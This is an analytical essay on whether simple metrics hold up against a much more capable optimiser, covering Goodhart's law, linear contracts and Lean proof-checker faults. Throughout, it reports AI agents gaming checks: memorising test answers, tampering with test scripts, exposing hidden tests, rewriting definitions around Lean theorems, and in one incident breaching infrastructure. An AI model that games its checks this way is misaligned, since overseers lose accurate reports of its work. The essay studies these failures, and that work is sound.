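# Whether simple metrics still protect against a far more capable optimiser

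## Simple metrics, richer measures and what a stronger optimiser can do

A metric is a rule that turns what somebody did into a score or a pass/fail verdict. Banking supervisors set minimum capital ratios, education ministries publish examination results, and AI developers score their models on collections of tests. The goal is what the people who set a metric actually want, such as a bank that survives a bad year or software that works, and the metric only stands in for it. An optimiser is whatever searches for ways to score well, whether a person, a firm, a training process or an AI system. Gaming, which AI researchers usually call reward hacking, means raising the score without serving the goal.

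A simple metric has few criteria, all of them public, and a mechanical procedure can check them with little effort. A richer measure has many criteria, leaves room for judgement, keeps parts hidden, or draws on several sources of evidence. Designers of metrics disagree about which kind resists gaming better, and most of their experience comes from people and firms gaming rules that other people wrote. Either side's conclusions might not hold for an optimiser far more capable than its measurers.

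### One program and two graders

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to write a small database program from a written specification. With a simple grader, the company runs twenty published tests and accepts the program if it passes them all. With a richer grader, the company also uses hidden tests, a review by an experienced engineer, and a count of the bugs that customers report over the next six months. In both cases, the company wants a database that keeps customers' data safe and returns correct answers.

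Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) provides notation that fits this case. G(s) is what a program s is really worth to the company, and M(s) is its score. The company cannot compute G(s), so it accepts every program whose M(s) reaches a threshold c, which is twenty out of twenty for the simple grader. The whole dispute is about programs with a high M(s) and a low G(s), and how hard an optimiser has to search to find one.

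*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this example at scale. It sets coding agents 30 tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent sees an average of 59 tests per task, each covering a single feature, while the researchers withhold an average of 93 that combine features. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, and a hidden test might combine all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, because the specification already includes these combinations. Every model could score close to full marks on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates varied widely, and among the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

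The optimiser in the example may be the agent, trying version after version overnight. It may also be the process that trained the agent, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines this as training in which a program checks each answer and returns the reward.

### What "simple" runs together

"Simple" can refer to at least four properties of a metric: few criteria, publication in full, a mechanical check, and a small trusted base, meaning the part of a checking system that must be correct for its verdicts to be reliable. These properties often occur together, but a metric can have some without the others. An engineer who decides whether she would ship a program applies one criterion, but her judgement is not mechanical. Ten thousand secret tests are mechanical without being few or public. A company can publish a forty-page review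 guide in full and still need a person to apply it.

The trusted base is the easiest of the four to overlook. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents a working directory containing the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs the tests. The agent could view, edit and run every file. Such a grader looks simple to anyone reading the test file, but its verdict is reliable only if the agent leaves the script alone, so the trusted base includes the agent being tested. Running the script on a separate machine removes the agent from the trusted base, but the operating system and whoever wrote the expected answers remain in it.

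None of these properties makes a metric complete. The company's twenty tests could have all four, but if none of them has two customers write to the same record at once, a database that corrupts such records would still pass every test. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows this on tasks built so that the researchers could compute the true reward exactly, for both the answer and the reasoning behind it. A check that scored only the final answer did no better than a coin toss at choosing between a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one, with an error rate of 0.504.

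### Three routes of gaming

In omission, the route just described, the optimiser can neglect part of the goal without lowering its score because the metric does not measure that part. This requires no cunning, and an agent that spends all its effort on the twenty tests and none on simultaneous writes may not know that it is neglecting anything. The gaps in *SpecBench* are therefore hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but a weak model that tries and fails to make its features work together leaves the same gap. The weaker models in their study did have larger gaps.

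False acceptance occurs when a metric passes something that its designers meant it to reject. The company wrote its joining test to catch programs that cannot join records. An agent can pass it with a program that stores the expected outputs of all twenty tests and looks them up, even though that program cannot join anything. One agent in Zhao and colleagues' study did this when its task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form that a machine can run. The agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

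Tampering means changing the measurement or its records without changing the thing measured. For example, the agent could edit the test script so that it always reports success. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed records of one of its own models working on coding tasks. The team flagged interference with the tests' expected results in 3.69% of attempts, interference with the software that runs the tests in 8.25%, and fitting the program to the visible tests in 30%. These figures count suspicious behaviour, much of which failed. The team had already hardened the environment, and attempts with either kind of interference passed less often than the model's average of about 60%.

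The richer grader can be gamed in the same ways. An agent might infer the hidden tests, write code that looks tidy to a hurried reviewer, or make the database fail without an error message so that customers report fewer bugs.

Whether an act counts as gaming also depends on the goal. In 4.32% of the attempts the Qwen Team reviewed, the model retrieved an existing solution, and 72% of those attempts passed. A company that only wants its bug fixed may be happy with a copy of the published fix. But if the company wants to measure how well the agent programs, or train it to program better, passing the same copy is a false acceptance.

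### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when people start using it for control. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later, better-known paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell made a related claim, arguably before Goodhart, that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

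Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures that go under Goodhart's name into four variants:

- *Regressional*: the score is the goal plus noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise. Among a thousand mediocre databases a few will pass all twenty tests by chance, and these are false acceptances without a culprit.
- *Extremal*: strong selection leads to unusual cases in which the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. This mostly works through omission. Human programmers who get the tested features right usually get simultaneous writes right too, but a program that an optimiser picked only for its test results carries no such assurance.
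- *Causal*: an intervention changes the score without passing through the goal, as when a teacher alters the marks in the register. Tampering is the plainest form.
- *Adversarial*: another party, with aims of its own, acts on its knowledge of the metric. It can use any of the three routes.

The match is loose because the variants describe why a statistical relation broke, while the routes describe where the grader let something through. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the causal variant covers only the regulator's own interventions, so an agent that edits the company's test script falls under the adversarial variant, even though it does its damage by causal means.

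### What "far more capable" means

Capability here is relative to the people who do the measuring. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, define an agent's optimisation power as the effective size of the space of strategies it can search, which depends on the size of the model, the length of its training, the actions open to it and the quality of its observations. A contest over metrics needs a somewhat broader notion. An optimiser is far more capable than its measurers when it has these advantages over them:

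- a larger set of actions, including some that the measurers did not think of when they wrote the metric;
- more search, so that it finds the rare program that passes and is worthless;
- a better model of the metric than the measurers have, good enough to predict hidden tests or a reviewer's blind spots;
- power over the measuring process, such as write access to the test script or influence over which bug reports reach the company.

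*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks in ten categories. Most of the tasks contained a clue to a forbidden shortcut, such as a file with the coordinates of a photograph that the agent was supposed to locate by eye. The overall cheating rate ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues than newer agents did and acted on fewer of those they found. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of more search by giving agents more rounds of revision. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests never closed, and in the worst cases it often widened.

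Most of the evidence on modelling the metric comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited scoring code while showing that they knew users did not want this. A year later METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation and in one task hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden test suite. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

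On power over the process, Phan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then breached a separate company, Hugging Face. They count reward gaming among the causes.

However, a model that can game a metric may not be inclined to. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a news report on a tracker by the security company Gray Swan, gives gaming rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate is good news about a model's conduct on those tests, but weak evidence that the metric would hold up against a model that tried to game it. METR also warns that if later models misbehave much less when evaluators can see them, they may have learned to evade detection.

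In every case above, people recognised the gaming afterwards by reading transcripts or comparing one set of tests with another. The dispute is ultimately about an optimiser that would have all four advantages over people at once, and whose gaming they could not recognise even from the records, which would look like success. Nobody has observed this, so claims about such an optimiser are extrapolations from the cases above.

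### The two positions

Defenders of simple metrics argue that an optimiser can exploit each criterion and each person who exercises judgement, so a grader with few checkable criteria and little human judgement is harder to game. An optimiser cannot flatter a mechanical check or wear it down. Outsiders can look for errors in a published metric, and if the code that must be trusted is short, engineers can examine it line by line. When the check measures exactly the goal, an optimiser of any strength can raise its score only by doing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, gives the example of a model that must draw a box around an object in an image and is scored on its overlap with the true box. The book adds that developers can reason in advance about what behaviour a known computation will encourage, and it limits the claim to tasks that a program can verify.

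Some training evidence also supports this view. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model in training learned to fool a specially tuned AI judge of mathematical answers with a single bracket or a long run of meaningless text. Training stayed stable with a rule-based check and with an untuned AI judge. On this view, the remaining problem is that simple metrics omit things, and anyone who reads twenty published tests can see what they omit.

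The opposing position is that a strong enough optimiser games every finite metric, and that richer measures fail more gradually. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a stark version of the first claim. In their mathematical model, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective defined on outcomes causes catastrophe unless its designers convey a prohibitive amount of information about what they want. The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Their example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator. The designers could patch either fault once they knew of it, but they cannot list all such faults beforehand.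 Marklund and colleagues also prove that the same kind of objective can do good while the agent's capabilities stay limited. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team similarly concludes from practice that no fixed reward stays effective as the model being trained improves.

In support of the second claim, Manheim argues that multiple metrics usually reward different, conflicting behaviour, which makes gaming harder. If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, the school is under pressure to cut science and art, and adding even a crude measure of those subjects relieves some of that pressure. He also recommends secret metrics, random weights, criteria chosen after the fact and human judgement, though these reduce simplicity, transparency and perceived fairness. The claim needs separate support because Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers any fixed objective, however rich.

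"More gradually" means graceful degradation, where true value falls slowly and visibly as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose the company replaces its agent with a stronger one every few months. If the grader degrades gracefully, each new database is a little worse than its score suggests, and complaints rise early enough for somebody to act. If it doesn't, the databases get better for several rounds, and then one passes every check but loses customers' records. A good early record is no protection, because optimising a proxy usually helps the true goal at first and harms it only past a breaking point (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), nobody can locate that point in advance for general-purpose AI.

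Pan and colleagues saw both kinds of decline in simulations. They trained agents of increasing size on nine flawed metrics. True reward fell under five of them, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly at some model size. In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was scored on average traffic speed instead of average journey time. Smaller models let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the main traffic moving fast and left the car's passengers stuck.

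## The argument that few checkable criteria leave little room for gaming

The argument for simple metrics has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each criterion can have a fault, and any two criteria can interact badly, so a metric with fewer criteria has fewer openings for gaming.
2. People can read a small checker line by line, or prove it correct.
3. Anyone can recompute a score from published criteria, so outsiders can spot gaming that the people in charge missed.
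4. An optimiser with no way to game the metric can raise its score only by doing the task, so extra capability turns into extra achievement.

Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, made a similar argument for simple bank rules. In AI, the argument is usually made for verifiable rewards. In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described these in *2025 LLM Year in Review* as "objective (non-gameable) reward functions". He thought this allowed much longer training than the older methods of imitating written examples and learning from human ratings, and he attributed most of the year's progress to that longer training.

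In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this the "verifier's law". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely follows solution quality, and solutions can be ranked. How closely the result follows quality matters most for gaming, because a check could have the other four properties and still measure the wrong thing.

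Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* that a model can still game a verifiable reward if the program checks something other than the goal.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise rests on arithmetic. If each criterion independently has a 2% chance of an exploitable fault, a metric with five criteria has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. With fifty criteria, the chance is about 64%, and the number of pairs that might interact rises from 10 to 1,225.

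But the room for gaming also depends on how the criteria combine. If a database must pass every test, a faulty test doesn't let it past the others, and adding a test can't let more programs pass. If the company adds up points instead, an agent can collect points from a faulty criterion while failing the rest.

Verma ran into this while training a small language model to answer questions by searching. He rewarded correct answers, added points for answers that drew on the retrieved text, and subtracted points for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from roughly 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to score well by appearing to research carefully, which was easier than answering correctly. Verma then multiplied the four extra terms by a factor close to zero whenever the answer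 was wrong. He reports that this stopped the gaming, even though all five criteria remained in place.

He also tried rewarding correctness alone. The model searched far more than it needed to, and training collapsed by about step 600. These are one practitioner's runs on a small model, and a collapse in training isn't the same as gaming. Still, they suggest that how criteria are combined can matter more than how many there are.

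The second premise depends on the size of the trusted base, which can be large even when the criterion is short. To check that "the tests pass", for example, a grader has to build and run the agent's code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend their own earlier work, treats that code as potentially hostile. Its graders rebuild each program from source and run it under an account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. They shut down the agent's processes before computing the reward. An agent also scores zero if the build fails, if fewer tests run than should have, or if grading takes too long, since otherwise it could pass by keeping the tests from running. The researchers attacked their own graders during development to look for further holes. Inspecting this checker means inspecting all of that machinery. Programs that verify mathematical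 proofs go furthest in keeping the trusted base small, but even they have had faults.

Publishing the criteria lets the optimiser read them too. This drawback shrinks as the optimiser gets more capable, because an optimiser that can infer hidden tests learns little from seeing them in print. The benefit may also shrink, because outsiders need to understand the work to check it, and a far more capable agent might write programs that they can't follow. They also need access to the work and not only its score, since they can't find a table of memorised answers in a program that the company keeps private.

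### A guarantee against unknown actions

The best formal support for simplicity comes from the economics of contracts. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who hires an agent without knowing everything the agent can do. Suppose the company from the earlier example hires a human contractor to build its database. Each action he could take costs him c and produces an output y, which may depend partly on luck. The company observes y but not the action, and pays him w(y), which can't be negative. It knows some of his possible actions, but he may have any number of others, and it doesn't estimate how likely these are. It judges each contract by the lowest average profit the contract could bring under any set of unknown actions.

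Under a linear contract, the company pays a fixed share α of output, so w(y) = αy. Carroll derives a minimum profit in three steps:

- By taking a known action with average output E[y] and cost c, the contractor can secure V = αE[y] − c. Extra options can't make him worse off, since he can ignore them, so whatever he chooses gives him at least V.
- His costs are never negative, so his average payment must also be at least V.
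- For each unit it pays him, the company keeps (1 − α)/α units. Its average profit is therefore at least V(1 − α)/α.

Suppose one known action always yields 100 at a cost of 25, and the contractor's share is one half. He can secure ½ × 100 − 25 = 25. Any action he prefers must pay him at least 25, so it must yield at least 50 on average, and the company keeps at least 25. This bound holds however many unknown actions he has, which makes the result attractive for a far more capable optimiser, whose options nobody can list.

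One half is also the best share to offer here. Carroll's formula for the best share, √(c/E[y]), gives √(25/100) = ½. With a share of either one third or three quarters, the guarantee drops to about 16.7.

A contract that fits the known action more closely can do much worse. Suppose the company pays 26 for an output of 100 and nothing for less. If the contractor has only the known action, he earns 1 and the company keeps 74, instead of the 50 it would keep under the half share. But he might also know of a free gamble that yields 100 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. It would earn him 1.30 on average, so he would take it, and the company's average profit would fall to 3.70. Under the half share, he would reject the gamble because it would earn him only 2.50 on average, far less than the 25 he would earn from the known action. In *Robust Incentives for Effort*, a short 2013 summary,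 Carroll notes that contracts designed for a fully known situation are often sensitive to its details and may even pay less for more output.

Carroll also proves that no other single contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. Any contract can be drawn as a curve, with output on the horizontal axis and payment on the vertical. An unknown action can mix outcomes, so its average output and average payment can lie anywhere inside a string pulled tight around the curve. The contractor accepts only points that pay at least what he can secure. Among those, Carroll takes the point that leaves the company the least profit and draws the straight line that touches the enclosed region there. This line never runs below the curve, so a contract that follows it pays the contractor at least as much at every output, and the company's worst case is no worse. Removing any fixed payment leaves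 a plain share of output, which is better still for the company.

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) extends the result to a principal who knows the cost and average output of every action but not how the output varies. A linear contract again gives the principal the best worst-case payoff. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes the result as holding under a broad range of assumptions.

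However, the guarantee ensures only that the principal still gains something from the contract. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, states that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal, which is true only in this limited sense. If the contractor discovers a free action that yields 60, he earns 30 instead of 25, while the company's profit falls from 50 to 30. He has used his extra capability to save himself effort, and output has fallen. So even when every assumption of the theorem holds, extra capability need not produce extra achievement. The survey also reports a drawback of simplicity in the setting with known averages, where the worst-case shortfall of linear contracts from the optimal contract grows in proportion to the number of actions.

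The theorem also supports only one kind of simplicity, payment in proportion to output, which is quite different from a pass mark of twenty out of twenty. It doesn't always favour a single criterion either, because if the principal can learn something about the lowest possible cost of an action from other observable quantities, Carroll's best contract is a weighted sum that can include all of them. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that choosing at random among linear contracts gives a strictly better guarantee than the best fixed contract whenever that contract pays a positive share. This helps only if the principal accepts randomness as protection against what she doesn't know.

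### When the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the company measures output correctly. Suppose the contractor can spend 5 to make worthless work look like an output of 100, either by getting it past faulty tests or by altering the results. He then earns 45 instead of 25, the company pays 50 for nothing, and the guarantee fails. The number of unknown actions now matters a great deal, because each one might be a cheap way to fake the output, and a more capable optimiser has more of them to try.

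*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which a neural network learned from a verifier that accepted some wrong answers, called hacks. When the hacked share started at 0.5, the acceptance rate rose while correctness fell throughout the recorded period. At 0.3, correctness began to fall only later. At 0.1, both rose throughout the recording, so a developer watching that run would have seen no harm from the faulty verifier. Karpathy's point about longer training therefore depends on the verifier. A sound one makes long training safe, but with a slightly faulty one, the damage may appear only after a long period of real progress.

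The company must also want nothing except the output it measures. Suppose the contractor skips the work needed to handle simultaneous writes, which cuts his cost from 25 to 5. The database still brings in 100 during the contract period, so he earns 45 and the company keeps 50. Later, corrupted records cost the company 80, leaving it 30 worse off than if it had hired nobody. This is omission, and no choice of α prevents it, because y doesn't include the loss.

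The more damage an agent can do, the less Carroll's guarantee is worth, even when the company does measure the damage. Carroll assumes that output has a known minimum, which he sets at zero. If the worst possible outcome were instead a loss of 1,000, his formula would turn the guarantee of 25 into a loss of about 207. The best contract would then pay the contractor a share of everything above that worst outcome, which becomes expensive.

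Finally, the contractor has to care about being paid. Carroll allows for small private benefits from bad actions, but he says the model doesn't suit cases where these could be very large, as when an agent could steal all the output. If the contractor could sell the customers' data for 200, a payment of 50 wouldn't stop him. He might still want a good score to keep his access, which would give him a reason to alter the logs that recorded the theft, and raising his pay wouldn't remove that reason.

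It isn't clear how much of this applies to training an AI model. Training involves no wage to divide, and halving every reward doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. A reward that rises in proportion to what the developer wants is still valuable, but a developer who could compute one would have little need for the theorem.

### Games and other tasks where the check is the goal

In chess and Go, the reward can match the goal exactly. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, and a short program can apply them. If a player's only goal is to win, the result fully measures success, so a strategy that wins is good play however strange it looks. Programs that learned only from the results of games against themselves play both games far better than any human.

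Wei's examples include Sudoku and the geometry problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and improves them by repeated checking, works on problems like this. Wei points out that overfitting is harmless here, because people only need a solution to this one problem. The company's database, by contrast, has to handle inputs that nobody has tried yet, and twenty tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

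Even when the rules are complete, an optimiser may be able to tamper with the system that applies them. An AI agent that plays chess on a computer could win by editing the file that stores the position. The rules of chess don't mention files, so whoever runs the match has to keep the agent away from them. Passing the check is therefore the same as achieving the goal only if the criteria include everything people want and cover every case that matters, and the optimiser can't reach the system that applies them.

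Few practical tasks meet all of these conditions. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes verifiers as exact in mathematics and code, and as proxies nearly everywhere else. That is accurate for a mathematics problem with a known answer, if people want only the answer. But it overstates how exact code verifiers are, since many programs in Zhao and colleagues' study passed the visible tests and failed hidden tests of the same specification. Verma rates the gap between the check and the goal as low for mathematical answers, low to medium for some kinds of code tests, and high for filling in web forms.

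Wei's example of a website like Instagram shows how easily people can overrate a check. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether such a site works properly. A layperson can see that photographs load and comments appear, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or will stay up when millions of people use it at once.

### Omissions in a short list

The main objection to simple metrics is that each criterion a designer removes is one more thing the optimiser can neglect. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that a verifier using an outdated policy, missing just one rule, gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 possible contexts.

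Defenders reply that omissions are easier to see in a short list. For example, *CUA-Gym* (2026) generates practice tasks for agents that operate computers. Some of the checks its model wrote in early versions gave credit merely because a spreadsheet file existed, so an agent could earn it with an empty file. One such check was two lines long and the fault was plain, but the same two lines would be easier to miss in a long set of criteria. An automatic scan for forbidden patterns now rejects such checks before anyone uses them.

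This reply has some force, but noticing an omission doesn't fix it. After a rejection, the model in *CUA-Gym* has to write a new check that looks inside the file, which takes more criteria than checking whether the file exists. Verma's five-part reward similarly grew from a correctness score that didn't measure how the model searched. A company that wants to keep its metric short must either accept the omissions it knows about or deal with them outside the metric, for example by not letting two customers write to the database at once.

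People also notice only the omissions they know to look for. An experienced engineer would soon see that none of the twenty tests covers simultaneous writes. But she can't notice a missing test for a kind of failure nobody has thought of, however short the list is. A far more capable optimiser would be more likely to find such failures, and a longer list might have caught some of them by accident.

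## Proof checkers: the simplest metric under pressure from AI

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Its check nearly matches the goal, because someone who asks whether a statement is true usually wants a correct proof, which is exactly what the program checks for. Mathematicians check research with Lean, one of the most popular proof assistants, and AI developers use it to reward and test models that write proofs. Since 2025, AI models have got past its checks several times, some during training or testing and others while helping people look for faults in it.

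### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof goes through four steps:

1. A person or an AI model writes the statement and a proof, usually as a series of tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction on n".
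2. Lean's front end runs the tactics, which fill in the details and produce a proof term, a single expression that spells out the whole argument.
3. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out the type of this term from fixed rules. By one of these rules, if f has type A → B and a has type A, then f(a) has type B. This is the familiar step from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B".
4. If the resulting type matches the statement, the kernel accepts the theorem. Otherwise it rejects it.

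Nobody has to trust the tactics, or the model that chose them, because a bad tactic should only produce a term that the kernel rejects. This makes the kernel the strictest form of a simple metric. It applies a single criterion mechanically, its rules are public, and the code that must be trusted is short. Nanoda, a complete independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, has fewer than 5,000 lines. A proof can also cover every possible case, unlike a list of tests.

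The drawback is that a single fault in the kernel can let through a proof of any statement. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if somebody gets the kernel to accept a proof of False, the statement that should have no proof, they can then use it to prove anything else. Logicians call such a fault a soundness bug. When one of the company's twenty tests is faulty, another might catch what it lets through, but the kernel has no other test to back it up.

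### Faults around the kernel

A user who sees Lean display no errors is relying on more than the kernel. The front end also has to send the theorem to the kernel and report the result.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a fault in Lean's front end. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in 2025 to write Lean proofs. Two of the claimed proofs were for problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. The proofs contained a hidden placeholder for a missing step. Lean normally warns about placeholders, but a second error stopped it before it could give the warning or pass the theorem to the kernel, and it displayed no error. The problems were ordinary competition problems, so the results didn't look suspicious. Lean 4.20.0 fixed the fault.

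Ammanamanchi and colleagues take this as a sign that models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim. A model that often used the tactic could have hit the fault by accident.

The training of LongCat-Flash-Prover, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, provides much better evidence. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the share of proofs that earned the reward rose sharply around the 80th training step. The reward required Lean to accept the file and the target theorem to keep its original wording. But the model could edit everything around the theorem, including helper definitions and commands that change how Lean reads the file. A theorem about prime numbers, for example, could keep its exact wording but become trivial if the model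 redefined "prime".

The team wrote a parser that breaks each submitted file into its parts and looks for such changes. They then went back to step 80 and resumed training with the repaired reward. To compare the two versions, they had each write proofs for 1,024 training problems and applied the checks one after another:

| Checks passed | Old reward (step 100) | Repaired reward (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
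| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The new parser also finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The old checks alone would have favoured the wrong model by 29 percentage points. The model trained on the old reward wrote 713 proofs that the old checks accepted and the new parser rejected. The paper's claim that the repair effectively suppressed cheating is too strong, because the model trained on the repaired reward still wrote 203 such proofs, or 29% of those that passed the old checks. It may have learned to write them before step 80, or the parser may reject some harmless proofs. The parser may also miss tricks the team didn't anticipate, so 48.7% may not be the share of real proofs.

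The paper attributes all of this to the software around the kernel. Acceptance by the kernel is only part of the metric. The proof must also be of the specified statement, with the specified definitions and from the specified axioms, which are assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. A separate program, comparator, enforces some of these requirements by checking proofs against a conservative list of axioms. It also forbids a tactic that settles questions by running compiled code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that using this tactic means trusting the entire compiler as well as the kernel, and that compiler faults have led to proofs of False.

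### Faults in the kernel

In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, and some in alternative checkers for Lean. It found none in Lean's official kernel, which was encouraging but showed only that one model had found nothing with a certain amount of effort. Four months later, people using AI found two soundness bugs in the official kernel within a week.

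Patrick Hulin found the first fault with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July (Lean, 2026). The kernel didn't reject stray variables in one kind of definition. The practical damage was small, because an attacker could exploit the fault only with a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Users who checked proofs with comparator were safe.

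The second was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. After nearly a century, nobody has proved it or found a counterexample. Lean and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted Kumar's disproof.

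Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, later wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. The bug involved nested inductive types, data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches each hold a list of smaller trees. For some of these, the kernel didn't check the type of one argument. Lean's front end does check it, but a program can bypass the front end and send a definition straight to the kernel. Comparator didn't help this time, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release notes.

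Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but the old version had an unrelated fault, a missing check on expressions that pick out one component of a larger object. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the argument that Lean's kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and its developers had fixed it, a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both faults were found at the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

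The release notes of 10 August from Lean (2026) list three further soundness bugs and a possible fourth. In one of the three, which affected users of comparator, the kernel could fail to recognise that a type was a statement and not ordinary data. The other two involved Lean's module system and a clash between users' names and names that the kernel uses internally. Several other changes added checks without fixing a known bug.

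Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, one of a public set of tests for proof checkers, records another kernel fault. To save time, the kernel first compared two expressions' hashes, short numbers computed from each expression, and skipped a slower comparison if the hashes differed. As a result, it could treat two expressions as equal at one stage and as different at another. A reader could easily miss such a fault even in a short program, because the shortcut looks sensible.

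In September the fault was again outside the kernel, this time in the function that Lean uses to extract part of a string. The security company Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of that theorem as correct. The fault affected every stable version up to that one, including the version with August's kernel fixes.

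### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel establishes only that a proof matches its formal statement. If that statement differs from what people meant, a correct proof can be worthless to them, and repairing the kernel will not help. In the terms used earlier, faults in and around the kernel cause false acceptance, while a statement that leaves out part of the intended problem is a case of omission.

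Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mismatches in five popular collections of Lean problems, whose 13 versions contain about 10,000 entries in total. Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the tools also produced machine-checkable evidence, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The versions overlap, and more than half of the 398 come from a single collection, so neither figure is an error rate.

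Some of the mismatches come from Lean's conventions. With natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. Others are translation errors. One problem asks for a proof that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The formal version omitted the requirement that the points be different, which made the statement false. Another problem concerns an infinite word whose shortest repeating block has length N. Its formal version required that no number below N be a period, which accidentally included zero. Every word trivially repeats after zero letters, so no word could meet the condition, and a prover could derive the conclusion from that contradiction without solving the intended problem.

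These errors can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Of two models that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. But pass rates fell when the researchers tested models on a version of another collection in which weakened statements had been repaired.

AI systems can also be the first to expose a mismatch. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof for Problem 124 in a database of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the statement it proved was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the proof appeared.

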